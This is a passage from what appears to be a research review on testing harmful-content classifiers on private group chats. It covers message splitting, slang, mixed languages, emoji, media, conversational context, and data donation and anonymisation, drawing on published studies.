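If the false positive rate is 2% per part and errors are independent, a harmless text cut into five parts has a 1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm. For a 500-word post cut into 17 parts of about 30 words, the chance is 29%. In practice, parts of the same text share a writer and a topic, so errors tend to occur together, and the rate for five parts would probably be between 2% and 9.6%. To keep that rate at 2% even if errors were independent, the developer would need a threshold that flags only 0.4% of harmless parts, which would lower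 recall.

Some models have false-positive rates far above 2%. Ghorbanpour and Fraser asked three small language models to judge texts one at a time. On the Wikipedia comments, 11% of which were toxic, the most accurate model (Qwen2.5) caught 94% of the toxic ones but flagged 22% of all comments. This implies it flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a harmless message with five parts would have about an even chance of a false alarm.

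Splitting a text can also hide harm that only the whole text conveys. Each sentence of a fear speech post may be a plain claim about a crime or a birth rate, and the post becomes threatening only when a reader reads the claims together.

A language model with a large input limit can process the whole text, but may overlook a harmful sentence among many harmless ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser built texts of 600 to 6,000 tokens by randomly mixing harmful and harmless sentences, and asked language models to list the harmful ones. Recall and precision both fell when they added harmless sentences and kept the number of harmful ones fixed. One model, LLaMA-3, found harmful sentences more often at the beginning of a text than at the end. It also did better on explicit abuse than on implied abuse.

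These models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Random sentences also don't connect to one another as they would in a real argument. A tester can check a current model by inserting the same harmful sentence at the start, middle and end of a long harmless message and comparing the results.

### Joining short messages

People in group chats can split a sentence across several short messages, which can cause errors if a classifier scores each message alone. The classifier may miss abuse when a pupil sends "nobody", "wants" and "you here" separately, and it may raise a false alarm when "kill" arrives a second before "the lights".

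Corazza and colleagues dealt with short messages in their role-played WhatsApp chats by joining consecutive messages from the same pupil. This gives the classifier texts closer in length to its training posts, but it also changes what the test counts. Suppose a chat has 900 messages, nine of them harmful, and joining turns them into 300 longer turns. If the nine are in different turns, prevalence rises from 1% to 3%. If they are fragments of three outbursts, each joined into one turn, prevalence stays at 1%, and missing one outburst counts as one error instead of three. Precision, recall and F1 from before and after joining are therefore not comparable, so classifiers should be compared on the same units.

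A rule that joins only adjacent messages would leave a threat in two pieces if somebody else's "lol" landed between them, as can happen in a busy group. A rule that ignores interruptions could attach an insult to an unrelated remark from ten minutes later. One compromise is to join messages from the same person within a short time limit. The tester can try a few limits on a handful of chats and read the results before choosing one.

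### Spelling and missing words

Verheijen's *WhatsApp with social media slang* directly compares the language of private chats and public posts in Dutch, using WhatsApp chats that young people donated in 2015 and tweets from 2011 by people of the same ages. The 34 chats had 216 contributors, so some must have been group chats. The table gives the number of each feature per 10,000 words.

| Feature | WhatsApp, ages 12–17 | Twitter, ages 12–17 | WhatsApp, ages 18–23 | Twitter, ages 18–23 |
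|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textisms | 1,131 | 565 | 728 | 429 |
| Typing errors | 138 | 29 | 58 | 16 |
| Omitted words | 621 | 391 | 493 | 424 |
| Interjections | 485 | 179 | 304 | 114 |
| Foreign words and phrases | 195 | 150 | 145 | 115 |

Textisms are unconventional spellings and abbreviations, such as "hjb" for "houd je bek" ("shut up"). Teenagers used twice as many of them on WhatsApp as on Twitter, and made nearly five times as many typing errors.

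The four years between the two collections could explain some of the difference, but Verheijen also had private text messages from 2011, the same year as the tweets. Young adults' texts contained 713 textisms per 10,000 words, close to the 728 on WhatsApp and well above the 429 on Twitter. Text messages had a length limit much like Twitter's, so neither the year nor the limit explains the gap between texts and tweets. Verheijen attributes the more standard spelling of tweets to their public audience. However, the texts and tweets came from different people, who may have had different habits.

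These differences are likely to lower recall. A classifier is unlikely to flag "hjb" if the term was not in its training data, and a typing error can disguise an insult in the same way. Omitted words can remove the target of an insult. Verheijen's count included missing pronouns, and many of the donated Instagram messages that the language model missed insulted someone without naming them. Interjections such as written laughter might help a classifier recognise a joke, but only if its training data contained enough of them.

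The shift in spelling is not enormous. Tweets contain slang too, and just over one in ten words in the teenagers' WhatsApp messages were textisms. Verheijen measured language, not classifier errors, so how much recall would fall is unknown. To estimate this, a tester could respell words in labelled public posts at the rate found in the target chats and run the classifier on them again. The test should match the age of the people in those chats, since the teenagers' WhatsApp messages had about 55% more textisms than the young adults'.

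### Mixed languages and scripts

People who share two languages often switch between them, which linguists call code-switching, or code-mixing when it happens within one utterance. In *Comparing the Level of Code-Switching in Corpora*, Gambäck and Das first measure the share of words that are not in a message's main language. A ten-word message with six Hindi words and four English words scores 0.4. Their fuller measure also counts the switches, because text that alternates at every word is probably harder to process than text that changes language once.

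Gambäck and Das expect people to switch languages more in chats than in tweets, since chats are less formal and people who mix languages tend to avoid doing so within a single tweet. Mixing was common in one collection from Facebook chat groups, where 28.5% of messages by speakers of English and either Hindi or Bengali used at least two languages, according to *Complexity Metric for Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2017).

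How often writers switch languages also depends on things other than the platform. In the collections that Gambäck and Das compared, 49% of English–Nepali tweets switched language within the tweet, but only 12% of utterances in a Dutch–Turkish chat collection did so. The Dutch–Turkish writers more often changed language between utterances, and the main language differed from that of the previous utterance 49% of the time. Joining consecutive messages from such a chat could turn several single-language texts into one mixed text.

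An English classifier will probably miss an insult in Hindi. It may also flag a harmless foreign word that looks like an English insult, such as the Swedish "slut", which means "end". People write Hindi in both Devanagari script and Latin letters, and spelling varies in Latin letters. The same insult can therefore take several forms, and a classifier trained on only one form may miss the others.

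Text that switches languages more often can still produce fewer errors. Gambäck and Das describe a 2014 competition in which systems had to identify the language of each word. Mandarin–English was the easiest pair because the two languages use different scripts. English–Nepali was the second easiest despite having the most switching, and Standard and Egyptian Arabic, which share much of their vocabulary, were the hardest. Harm detection is a different task, but the result is a reason to report errors separately for each language and script, since an overall score could hide a complete failure on one of them.

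### Emoji, hashtags and mentions

In the Indian WhatsApp groups, 52% of fear speech messages contained emoji, compared with 44% of messages overall. Saha and colleagues found that some emoji stood for Hindu nationalist symbols and others portrayed Muslims as demons. Developers often delete emoji when they clean text, and Saha and colleagues did so for some of their analyses. A classifier can then miss an insult that was expressed in emoji, or wrongly flag a joke because the laughing face that marked it is gone.

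Keeping emoji helps only if the classifier has learned what they mean. In Verheijen's data, emoji appeared only on WhatsApp, while the tweets had about twice as many emoticons typed with punctuation marks, such as ":-)", as the WhatsApp messages. The tweets were from 2011, so this difference mainly matters for classifiers trained on old data.

A classifier trained on public posts may also have learned to depend on hashtags and @-mentions, which private messages may lack. Researchers often find harmful posts by searching for hashtags, so a tag such as "#SendThemBack" may appear in many harmful training posts and few harmless ones, and the classifier can then give it too much weight. Members of a private group have little need for hashtags because they are not trying to reach strangers, and the same opinion without the tag may score below the threshold. An @-mention can also signal that a public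 post is attacking someone, while a chat message may just say "you".

*Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection* (Zhao, Patwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version of this problem. Platforms differ in whom people attack and how openly, so a classifier can mistake the habits of a platform's users for signs of hate. Models trained mostly on explicit hate also do poorly on hate expressed through sarcasm or stereotypes. Zhao and colleagues built a system that tries to separate a writer's intent from the style and target. The system had an average macro F1 of 0.81 when trained on one style and tested on the other, 13% better than the best earlier method. They tested it on social media posts, so the gain may not carry over to private chats.

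An easy check is to delete the hashtags and mentions from labelled public posts and run the classifier again. If recall drops sharply, the classifier will probably also miss more harmful messages in chats.

### Fear speech and the change of category

The WhatsApp study by Saha and colleagues could be read as evidence that tools built for public posts fail on chat messages. A typical fear speech post in their data describes real or invented crimes by Muslims, warns that they will take over and asks readers to spread the word, often without a single insult. Three annotators labelled each post, and 1,142 of the 4,782 distinct posts were fear speech. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for more than two annotators, was only 0.36.

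Existing tools did badly on these posts. Flagging any post that contained a term from a list of hateful terms used in India gave a macro F1 of 0.53. A ready-made hate speech model scored 0.49. Flagging nothing would have scored a little over 0.40. Perspective API gave fear speech an average toxicity score of 0.48, compared with 0.57 for hate speech.

But these tools were not designed to find fear speech. A hate speech model may be right, by its own definition, not to flag a post that contains no insult or expression of hatred. Post length was also a problem for the term list, because a harmless post of several hundred words has many chances to include a listed term.

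In the Perspective comparison, the hate speech came from 155 posts in an existing Twitter dataset, while the fear speech came from WhatsApp. The gap between 0.48 and 0.57 could therefore be due to differences in the kind of speech, the platform, the length of the posts or their language.

In a later study, *On the rise of fear speech in online social media*, some of the same researchers (Saha, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) labelled about 10,000 posts from a single platform, Gab, a public social network with little moderation. Perspective's average score was 0.51 for fear speech, 0.69 for hate speech and 0.47 for normal posts. Fear speech scored almost the same as normal posts even on a public platform, so the change of category is enough to explain the low WhatsApp scores. The move to WhatsApp may have lowered them further, but measuring that would require messages from both platforms labelled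 for the same kind of harm.

Training on WhatsApp data helped, though not enough for practical use. The best of the 2021 models was the version of XLM-RoBERTa that used the beginning and end of each post. Its macro F1 was 0.71, but its precision for fear speech was only 0.51. About half its flags were therefore wrong, even though fear speech was far more common in the dataset than in the groups as a whole. The gap of 18 to 22 points between this model and the existing tools does not measure transfer loss, because those tools were designed to detect something else. The researchers examined 200 of the model's errors and found that it sometimes relied on common words irrelevant to fear speech, and sometimes detected the reference to Muslims but not the fear.

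Saha and colleagues suggest training a fear speech model on data from open networks such as Facebook and applying it to WhatsApp, but they did not test this. They found some of the same messages on Facebook and YouTube, so the approach is plausible for widely shared texts but less promising for messages that people write for their own group.

The model trained on Gab had a macro F1 of 0.63. Saha and colleagues ran it on about 4.1 million tweets that matched keywords from fear speech topics, and it marked about 10% of them as fear speech. That estimate depends on the model's error rates being similar on Gab and Twitter, an assumption that transfer tests check.

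*"You are doomed!" Crisis-specific and Dynamic Use of Fear Speech* (2024) has since extended this work to Telegram, using a BERT classifier to study fear speech by protest and extremist movements. Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner (2026), in *From Emotion to Expression*, reviewed 37 datasets that could help with the task. Those made specifically for fear speech came from WhatsApp, Telegram and Gab.

Definitions of fear speech have also become broader. In the 2021 study the target had to be an ethnic or religious group, but Shankaran and colleagues include threats attributed to institutions and other entities. They note that frightening messages, such as anti-smoking campaigns, need not be hostile. A classifier with too loose a definition could flag health warnings in a family chat, so anyone reusing a fear speech dataset should check its definition as well as its platform.

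### Images, video and voice notes

Text classifiers cannot score messages that have no text, which is a serious limitation on WhatsApp. In *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025), images and videos made up nearly half the messages in the donated groups. A fact-checker labelled about 2,000 items that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times". The harmful ones spread mainly as images and videos.

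However, most of these harmful messages were misinformation (401 instances), with 116 instances of propaganda and only 111 of hate speech. The labels also covered only widely forwarded items, so we can learn little from them about a picture that one pupil makes to humiliate another.

The effect on recall is easy to calculate. If the classifier covers only text, then

overall recall = recall on text × share of harmful messages that are text

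If a classifier has a recall of 0.80 on text, but only 60% of harmful messages are text and it detects none of the others, its overall recall is 0.48. A study that tests only text would still report 0.80.

Software can convert some of the other messages into text. Character recognition can extract the words from an image, but without the picture, "so pretty" over an unflattering photograph will look like a compliment. Speech recognition can transcribe a voice note, but it loses the tone of voice and may get slang or mixed languages wrong. Three minutes of speech can produce over 400 words, enough to exceed the input limit of many classifiers. A video may need both methods, and neither helps if it shows someone being humiliated without any speech or on-screen text.

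A developer could instead use a model that processes images or sound directly, but training data are scarce. Of the 37 datasets that Shankaran and colleagues reviewed, two included images, two were audiovisual and one combined several formats. Saha and colleagues collected images, video and audio from the Indian WhatsApp groups, but their fear speech dataset contains only text.

Testers can easily overlook this gap, because a WhatsApp chat exported without media has only a placeholder where each picture or recording was. Deleting the placeholders removes those messages from the count. The tester should report how many placeholders there were and state that the measured recall applies only to text. Missing pictures can also make the remaining text harder to label, since "That's literally you" may be affectionate under a photo of a kitten and cruel under one of a pig.

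## How conversation and relationships change a message's meaning

The right label for a chat message often depends on what the members know about one another. Some of this knowledge appears in earlier messages, which a developer can add to the classifier's input. Researchers have tested how much this helps, but mostly on public threads and often with only one earlier comment as context.

### Harmless words and friendly threats

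Suppose a school choir has a group chat. On Monday Maya's voice cracks during a solo, and that evening Jonas posts "encore!" On Thursday Maya asks what time rehearsal starts. Jonas, Tom and Zoe each reply "encore!" and nobody tells her the time. A few minutes later Tom admits he ate the last of Zoe's birthday cake. Zoe writes "I'll kill you, you greedy pig", and Tom answers with a heart and a picture of the new cake he has bought her.

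A classifier that scores one message at a time would probably let every "encore!" through and flag Zoe's message, and both decisions would be wrong. "Encore!" is normally praise, but here three people are using it to mock a fourth. Zoe's message contains a threat and an insult, but she and Tom are close friends and both know she is joking.

The harm to Maya comes from repetition and from several people joining in. She might have laughed at Monday's "encore!", and it is hard to say which later one turned teasing into harassment. Some researchers therefore label a whole exchange rather than each message. *Prediction of Cyberbullying Incidents on the Instagram Social Network* (2015) defines cyberbullying by how often negative comments occur and whether there is an imbalance of power, and applies the label to a picture together with its comments. Under this definition, many exchanges that contained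 swearing or aggression were not bullying.

Exclusion is even harder to detect. Nobody answered Maya's question, so there is no reply for a classifier to flag. If the others set up a second group without her, the only sign in the first might be that people stop posting.

The label can also depend on who is speaking and about whom. People sometimes reclaim a slur against their own group and use it among themselves with affection, while the same word from an outsider may be abuse. The Contextual Abuse Dataset, a collection of Reddit posts that annotators labelled in the context of their threads, has a separate category for non-hateful slurs. Members also talk about absent people, often by nickname, and an outsider may not know whether a nickname refers to a teacher, a pet or another member of the chat.

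### How often context changes human labels

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of crowd workers. One group read each comment alone. The other also read the discussion title and the comment just before it. The label differed for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine were labeled toxic only with context and four only without it.

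A larger follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), compared toxicity labels for 10,000 comments from news sites. Five annotators read each comment with the one it replied to, while earlier annotators had read the comment alone. The yes-or-no label stayed the same for 94.7% of comments. The share of annotators who called a comment toxic changed more often, falling for 24.3% of comments and rising for 9.6%.

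Context had a bigger effect on tweets. For *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) took 8,018 tweets from the Founta dataset that had at least one earlier tweet in their thread. Crowd workers labelled the tweets with the earlier ones visible, and about three months later the same pool of workers labelled them without that context. The workers called 18% of the tweets abusive without context, but only 10% with it. Much of the difference came from swearing. The correlation between profanity and the "abusive" label was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it. Menini and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people who are close often swear at each other without meaning to offend.

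Some of these changes are noise, since annotators can disagree even when they have the same information. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) re-examined the 1,070 tweets whose label had changed. One of the three read them all and judged that context had been necessary for 55%. In another 31%, one of the two labels was a mistake, and the remaining 14% were unclear. By this count, about 590 tweets, or 7% of the collection, needed context, which is close to the 5% found on Wikipedia and the news sites.

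Figures like these are the basis for saying that context-sensitive posts are rare. But most posts are harmless with or without context, so a small share of all posts can be a large share of the harmful ones. The published counts make it possible to work this out for two of the studies:

| | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled | 250 | 8,018 |
| Harmful when read alone | 11 | 1,472 |
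| Harmful when read in context | 16 | 800 |
| Harmful both ways | 7 | about 600 |

A classifier that perfectly reproduced the labels people give to posts read alone would have a precision of 0.64 (7/11) and a recall of 0.44 (7/16) on the Wikipedia comments, judged against the labels people give in context. On the tweets, its precision would be 0.41 and its recall 0.75. The Wikipedia figures are based on very few toxic comments, and labelling mistakes make all four figures lower than they should be. Still, although context changes few labels overall, a classifier that ignores it could make many errors on the messages that matter most.

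The news comments may be an even more extreme case. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) calculate that annotators called 7.2% of the replies toxic without the parent comment and only 1.2% with it. A classifier that matched the first set of labels would have a precision of at most 0.17 (1.2 / 7.2) on the second. However, the two sets came from different annotators, who may have had different standards. The tweets are better evidence because the same pool of workers labelled them both times.

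### Whether "rare" applies to private chats

The 5% figure comes from conversations between people who mostly know each other only online, if at all, and annotators saw only one comment as context. Pavlopoulos and colleagues call this context narrow, but when they tried showing annotators more of the discussion, the annotators tended to ignore it altogether.

They also left out comments of fewer than ten characters, which would exclude "Encore!" The news comments averaged 57 words, long enough for many to be clear without the parent comment. A chat message of two or three words usually depends much more on what came before.

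The tweet data suggest that context may matter more when the conversation history is longer. Annotators who saw the context called 12% of tweets abusive when there was one earlier tweet, and 6% when there were six or more. Part of this gap isn't due to context, because annotators also called fewer tweets in the longer threads abusive when they read them alone (14%, compared with 20%). But context cut the number of abusive labels by 56% in the longer threads, compared with 42% in those with one earlier tweet. The longer threads may have differed in other ways, and they contained only 165 tweets that seemed abusive alone.

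Most messages in private chats are arrangements and small talk, which nobody would call harmful in any context, so the share of all messages that need context to be judged correctly could be 5% or less. Among messages that a classifier flags, the share that need it is probably higher than in public threads, because friends swear at and tease each other so much. Neither figure appears to have been published for private groups.

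A tester can estimate both by having people label the same messages with and without the history. They should also label some messages twice under the same condition. If 3% of labels change between those repeats, much of a 5% change with context could be ordinary inconsistency in labeling.

### Ways to give a classifier the conversation

The simplest method is to join the earlier messages to the one being scored. The classifier then receives a single block of text and may not recognize where the latest message begins. If somebody writes "see you at six" just after Zoe's threat, "I'll kill you", the classifier may flag the harmless message because of Zoe's words.

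Joining earlier comments to the latest one also uses up the classifier's input limit. Anuchitanukul and colleagues tested this approach on Reddit conversations in which the earlier comments had 141 words on average. F1 for hate speech fell from 0.80 with the latest comment alone to 0.67 with the joined text, and they attribute the drop to truncation.

A better format marks the boundaries. BERT can take the history and the latest message as two separate texts. For a language model, a developer can put the writer's name before each message, then repeat the message the model should judge. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) use a prompt of this kind to find likely hate speech for *ToxiREX*, a dataset of Reddit threads in six languages. Names would show whether three people each wrote "encore!" once or one person wrote it three times. Anonymisation can remove this information unless each person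 keeps the same code throughout the chat, including when others mention them.

The *ToxiREX* prompt contains the full conversation, so it can include replies to the comment in question. These replies are often useful, as when Tom's heart emoji gives good evidence that he took Zoe's threat as a joke. But a system that flags messages as they arrive won't have the replies yet, so a test of it should leave them out.

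Most developers limit the history to a window of recent messages. If the window holds ten messages, Monday's "encore!" may have dropped out of it by Thursday. A longer window keeps it but requires more computing, since the model has to process many of the same messages again each time a new one arrives. It also includes more old quarrels that could cause a false alarm.

The right number of earlier messages to include depends on how fast people write. In a set of harassment cases that Lu and colleagues prepared from the Instagram messages, 21 earlier messages covered the whole preceding hour about 75% of the time. A busy group can send that many in a few minutes. For language models, the input limit is now less of an obstacle. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) tests whether two open models can predict that a discussion on GitHub, a site for software developers, will turn toxic. The models could receive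 up to 32,000 tokens of earlier comments, enough for many hundreds of short messages. The researchers removed the oldest comments only from discussions that exceeded this limit.

### Whether the extra messages reduce errors

A fair test of whether conversation history helps a classifier compares similar models with and without the history, using one set of labels made with context. Menini and colleagues changed both the input and the labels. Their BERT model had a macro F1 of 0.89 on tweets alone and about 0.76 with the earlier tweets, and the drop remained when both versions of the data had the same number of abusive tweets. This does not mean that the history made the classifier worse. Labels made in context are evidently harder to predict, perhaps because swearing is a less reliable clue.

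Pavlopoulos and colleagues did keep the labels fixed. They used 10,000 Wikipedia comments, labelled by annotators who could see the parent comment, and found that giving classifiers the parent comment too did not consistently improve them. For example, it raised the probability that Perspective ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one from 79.3% to 81.9%, a gain they could not distinguish from chance. But only 151 of the comments were toxic, which left about 30 in each test set, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

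Anuchitanukul and colleagues tested models on several datasets. They joined the conversation history and the latest message into one text, and also built models that encode the two separately and then combine them. The table gives F1 for the harmful class, with the best of their three designs in the last column.

| Test data | Latest message only | Joined text | Separate encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
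| Tweets from Menini and colleagues | 0.403 | 0.383 | 0.413 |
| Only those tweets whose label changed with context | 0.194 | 0.195 | 0.220 |
| Conversations with chatbots | 0.748 | 0.737 | 0.765 |
| Contextual Abuse Dataset | 0.511 | 0.478 | 0.525 |
| Only the abusive posts in it that needed context | 0.562 | 0.550 | 0.681 |

Most of the gains are between one and three points, and picking the best of three designs inflates them a little. (The paper's text gives gains of 0.14 and 0.17 on the two sets of tweets, but its results table gives 0.010 and 0.026.) The exception is the last row, where every post is abusive. Precision there is always 1, so the F1 scores can be converted to recall, which rose from 39% to 52%. Context helped on the posts that needed it, though the model still missed almost half of them. Some of the gain could have come from flagging more posts in general.

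Xenos and colleagues found a similar pattern with Perspective. Adding the parent comment clearly reduced its error only on comments where context had changed the share of annotators who saw toxicity by at least 20 percentage points. The effect was not visible when all comments were counted together. A test on chats should therefore report separate results for messages whose label depends on the history, because an average over all messages could hide a useful improvement.

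Other studies have had mixed results. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) lists F1 gains of two to six points from context such as earlier comments and article titles, but reports that adding general context often made little difference or worsened performance.

### Language models with and without the parent comment

Newer language models are much better than BERT at following a conversation, but they still make some errors when given context. Yue and Vance tested seven language models on news comments and found that all of them tended to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, flagged 12% of the harmless comments that contained no form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human annotator flagged 6% and 10%, respectively.

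Replies deeper in a thread contain "you" more often, so Haiku wrongly found that toxicity rises as a thread goes on. Adding the parent comment, which might have shown that "you" was just part of an ordinary reply, made the error larger. Among replies, Haiku's toxicity rate rose 1.29 percentage points per level faster than the human-labeled rate when the model received the reply alone, and 1.59 points faster when it also received the parent. For the larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference barely changed (1.41 points without the parent and 1.42 with it). In a test without the parent, telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic also made the error larger.

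Including the parent comment also changed which toxic replies the models flagged. With it, Haiku flagged 73% of toxic replies to civil comments and 69% of toxic replies to toxic ones, while Qwen2.5, an older and smaller model, flagged 27% and 17%. Neither model had this gap without the parent comment. Models may rate an insult as milder when it follows another insult. If the same happens in group chats, adding context could make it harder to detect several members attacking one person.

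People in private chats constantly address each other, so the false alarms could be a serious problem there. But in conversations between people and chatbots, where most harmless turns also address the other party, Haiku was no more likely to flag a harmless turn if it contained "you", although it did flag turns with three or more such words more often. A tester could change "you" to "they" in a sample of harmless chat messages and count how many flags disappear.

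More message history does not guarantee accurate classification either. The language model that Lu and colleagues used tended to flag slang and joking on its first pass, even when it had 50 earlier messages. They did not run the model without the history for comparison.

Two checks can show how a model uses context. The first is to replace the earlier messages with some from an unrelated chat. If the scores hardly change, the model hardly uses the history. The second is to insert an insult from another member before a harmless message. If the model starts flagging the harmless message, it is wrongly attributing one member's insult to another.

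### Scoring a message or a whole conversation

A classifier can also give one score to a whole conversation. This suits harm such as the mockery of Maya, where no single message is clearly harmful. But a moderator still has to find the harmful part of a flagged conversation, and the harm may already have happened by the time the conversation is scored. Training is also harder, because 10,000 labelled messages may provide only 200 conversations as training examples. In a group chat that runs for years, the developer must also decide where one conversation ends and the next begins.

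Figures from 2026 seem to show that conversation-level detection works worse for bullying. Ma, Alsoubai and colleagues (2026), in *From "Fail Fast" to "Mature Safely"*, describe MOSafely, a dashboard that lets teenagers upload their private messages and review the risks that classifiers find. They give these F1 scores:

| | Single messages | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberbullying | 82% | 63% |
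| Sexual risk | 87% | 90% |

The gap between 82% and 63% could come from the data, the models or the share of bullying in each test set, because this was not a controlled comparison. The message and conversation classifiers have different designs, and Ma and colleagues did not test them in this study. They interviewed 33 online safety experts, who watched a video of the dashboard with invented data. The paper credits the already trained classifiers to three earlier publications and does not describe the test data behind the scores. The same table gives the image classifier an accuracy of 60% and an F1 of 89%. At least one of those scores must be wrong or measure something unusual, because in a yes-or-no test an accuracy of 60% limits F1 to 75%.

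A fair comparison would run both kinds of classifier on the same chats and count errors in the same unit. For example, the tester could count a conversation as flagged if the message classifier flags any message in it. But if that classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 50 messages has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two or three flags would reduce that chance, but would miss a conversation in which only one message is a serious threat.

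### What the chat history leaves out

Even a model that reads every message since the group began misses some context, because members also meet in person, call each other and use other apps. Maya's voice cracked at a concert, and if Jonas had made his first joke about it in the corridor instead of posting it, no amount of chat history would explain why "encore!" was cruel. Zoe's threat was a joke because of her friendship with Tom, which exists mostly outside the group. If they fell out, she could send the same words and mean them.

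The messages may not show power or fear either. Maya might reply with a laughing face because she enjoys the teasing or because she is afraid to object. A classifier could use her reply as evidence that the joke was friendly and so misclassify it.

Asking members can fill some of these gaps. MOSafely estimates whether the other person is a stranger, friend, partner or relative, and lets the teenager correct both the estimate and the risk label. One expert in the study doubted that young people would distinguish consistently between a friend and an acquaintance, and another worried that a teenager would relabel real bullying as a friend's teasing. Outsiders can mistake teasing for bullying, so a tester needs to decide whose judgement will count before measuring any classifier against it.

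## Collecting and labelling private messages for a test

Data donation is the best way to collect private messages for testing a classifier, though it often misses small groups. Public-link groups, user reports, role-play and chats written by language models are easier to use, but most of them will probably make the classifier seem to work better than it would in a private group. Labelling the messages requires as much care as collecting them, because people who read the same chat often disagree about what is harmful.

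### How people donate their chats

Garimella and Chauchard designed WhatsApp Explorer for visits in person, partly because donating requires a second screen and many people in India and Brazil have only a phone. A donation goes as follows:

1. A research associate explains the study and hands over a flyer about anonymisation, whom to contact and how to withdraw.
2. If the person agrees, they scan a QR code with WhatsApp. This links their account to the researchers' server, much as it would link to a laptop.
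3. The associate's tablet shows a list of the donor's groups. The donor can give only those with at least four members and at least 15 messages in the past two weeks.
4. The tool preselects every eligible group, and the donor deselects any they would rather keep private. They also choose whether to share the last two months of messages, the next two months or both.
5. The tool anonymises the messages and uploads them without showing them to the associate. If the donor is sharing future messages, the link closes automatically after two months.
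6. The donor answers a short survey about themselves and up to five of their groups, and later receives a reward such as phone credit.

Finding donors is harder than transferring the data. Garimella and Chauchard first approached a random sample of people in one district of Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, and fewer than 15% donated. More than half had no smartphone or internet data, or hardly used WhatsApp. The researchers then set quotas for different parts of the population and had many associates each recruit a few people near their own homes.

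Liu and colleagues used quotas to build a much larger collection in Uttar Pradesh between October 2023 and June 2024. They randomly chose 10 districts and 10 villages in each, then recruited donors in every village until the sample matched the census by age, caste and religion. They did not try to match gender. About 3,500 people donated 5.16 million messages from 5,953 groups. Of these messages, 51% were text, 41% images and 8% video.

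These are real messages, and many come from groups that researchers could not have joined through a public link. But the groups are large, with a median of 104 members, and Liu and colleagues report that most groups discussed subjects such as politics, religion, caste and the region. The rules about size and activity exclude many other groups. In Garimella and Chauchard's pilots, donors had an average of about 16 groups in India and 23 in Brazil, but only 3.3 and 5 were eligible. Donors also had well over 100 one-to-one conversations each, and they could not donate any of them.

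Messages in a large political group probably resemble public posts more than a family's messages do, so testing a classifier on them is likely to overestimate its recall in small groups. The test may also underestimate how often the classifier flags harmless messages in small groups, since people in a group of 100 have less reason to insult each other affectionately.

Donors can also hold back groups. Judging by the pilot figures, they shared about 87% of their eligible groups in India and 79% in Brazil. The missing groups could easily include the ones in which a donor was bullied or wrote something shameful. The sample would then contain too little harmful speech, which would lower the classifier's measured precision. Donors who know that researchers will receive their future messages may also write more carefully, so past messages are safer for a test.

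Recruitment can also raise the share of harmful messages in a sample. For *Personally Targeted Risk vs. Humor*, Park, Gracie and colleagues (2024) collected Instagram conversations from 100 people aged 13 to 21, but accepted only people who had at least two direct messages that had made them or someone else feel uncomfortable or unsafe. The participants marked 13% of their 11,062 conversations as unsafe, which is probably higher than the share among young people in general.

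A tester studying small groups could ask every member for consent. This may be practical for a family or a group of flatmates, and the tester could also ask members what the messages meant. But a bully is unlikely to agree, and a victim may be afraid to, so the groups that take part will tend to be friendlier.

### Why 111 hateful items give no prevalence

The fact-checker who labelled harm for Liu and colleagues judged only 2,019 items, all of them marked "forwarded many times" and shared between October and December 2023. Of these, 111 (5.5%) were hate speech. (The published categories add up to only 1,777 items, and the paper does not account for the other 242.)

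That percentage cannot be applied to ordinary messages, because an insult typed for one group and never forwarded could not have entered the sample. Only about 1.4% of the messages in the collection had been forwarded five or more times, while at least 70% had never been forwarded. If 5.5% of the widely forwarded messages were hateful, those hateful messages would make up 0.08% of all messages. That would also be the total prevalence if none of the remaining messages were hateful, but if one in a hundred were, the total would be about 1.1%. We cannot tell from the labels which figure is closer.

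The items are also not much use for testing a text classifier, because videos made up 86.9% of the hate speech, which leaves at most 15 hateful texts or images. Annotators would have to label a random sample of all messages to estimate prevalence. Liu and colleagues say privacy restrictions prevented them from classifying the whole collection.

### What anonymisation removes

Garimella and Chauchard do not ask the other members of a group for consent, so they rely on anonymisation to protect them. Software blurs faces and car number plates in most pictures. It also replaces names, phone numbers and email addresses with codes, and the researchers then delete the key. Before any analysis, trained staff check the result and remove places, identification numbers and references to a person's physical, mental, economic, cultural or social attributes.

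Hateful messages often attack the personal details that redaction removes. "Marek should go back to Poland" could become "NAME should go back to PLACE", which could be a holiday suggestion. The classifier may miss the redacted message, which lowers recall. If the annotators also read the redacted version, they may label it harmless. The test would then not count it as a harmful message, and the measured recall could be too high.

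Anonymisation procedures differ, so a tester needs to know exactly what was removed. *Synopsis* (2025), a paper on privately measuring trends in encrypted messages, describes a lighter version of WhatsApp Explorer's anonymisation, which gives senders pseudonyms but removes only phone numbers and email addresses from the text. The tester can apply the same procedure to labelled public posts and run the classifier on them before and after redaction. Any drop in recall would be due to the redaction, not the move to private chats.

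Anonymisation rarely makes the data safe to publish, because a group member may recognise a conversation even with the names removed. Garimella and Chauchard promise donors that the data will stay within the main research team, so other researchers cannot check the labels or try a newer classifier on the same messages. The team can still publish its labelling instructions, code and full tables of counts. It could also offer to run other people's classifiers on its own server and return only the results.

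Researchers who collect chats to find threats and abuse should also expect to need a plan for what to do if they find evidence of a crime or of a child in danger. Garimella and Chauchard promise to consult an ethics board within three days. They decide each case separately, because politics in India and Brazil can change quickly and the courts there may be politically biased.

### Public-link groups

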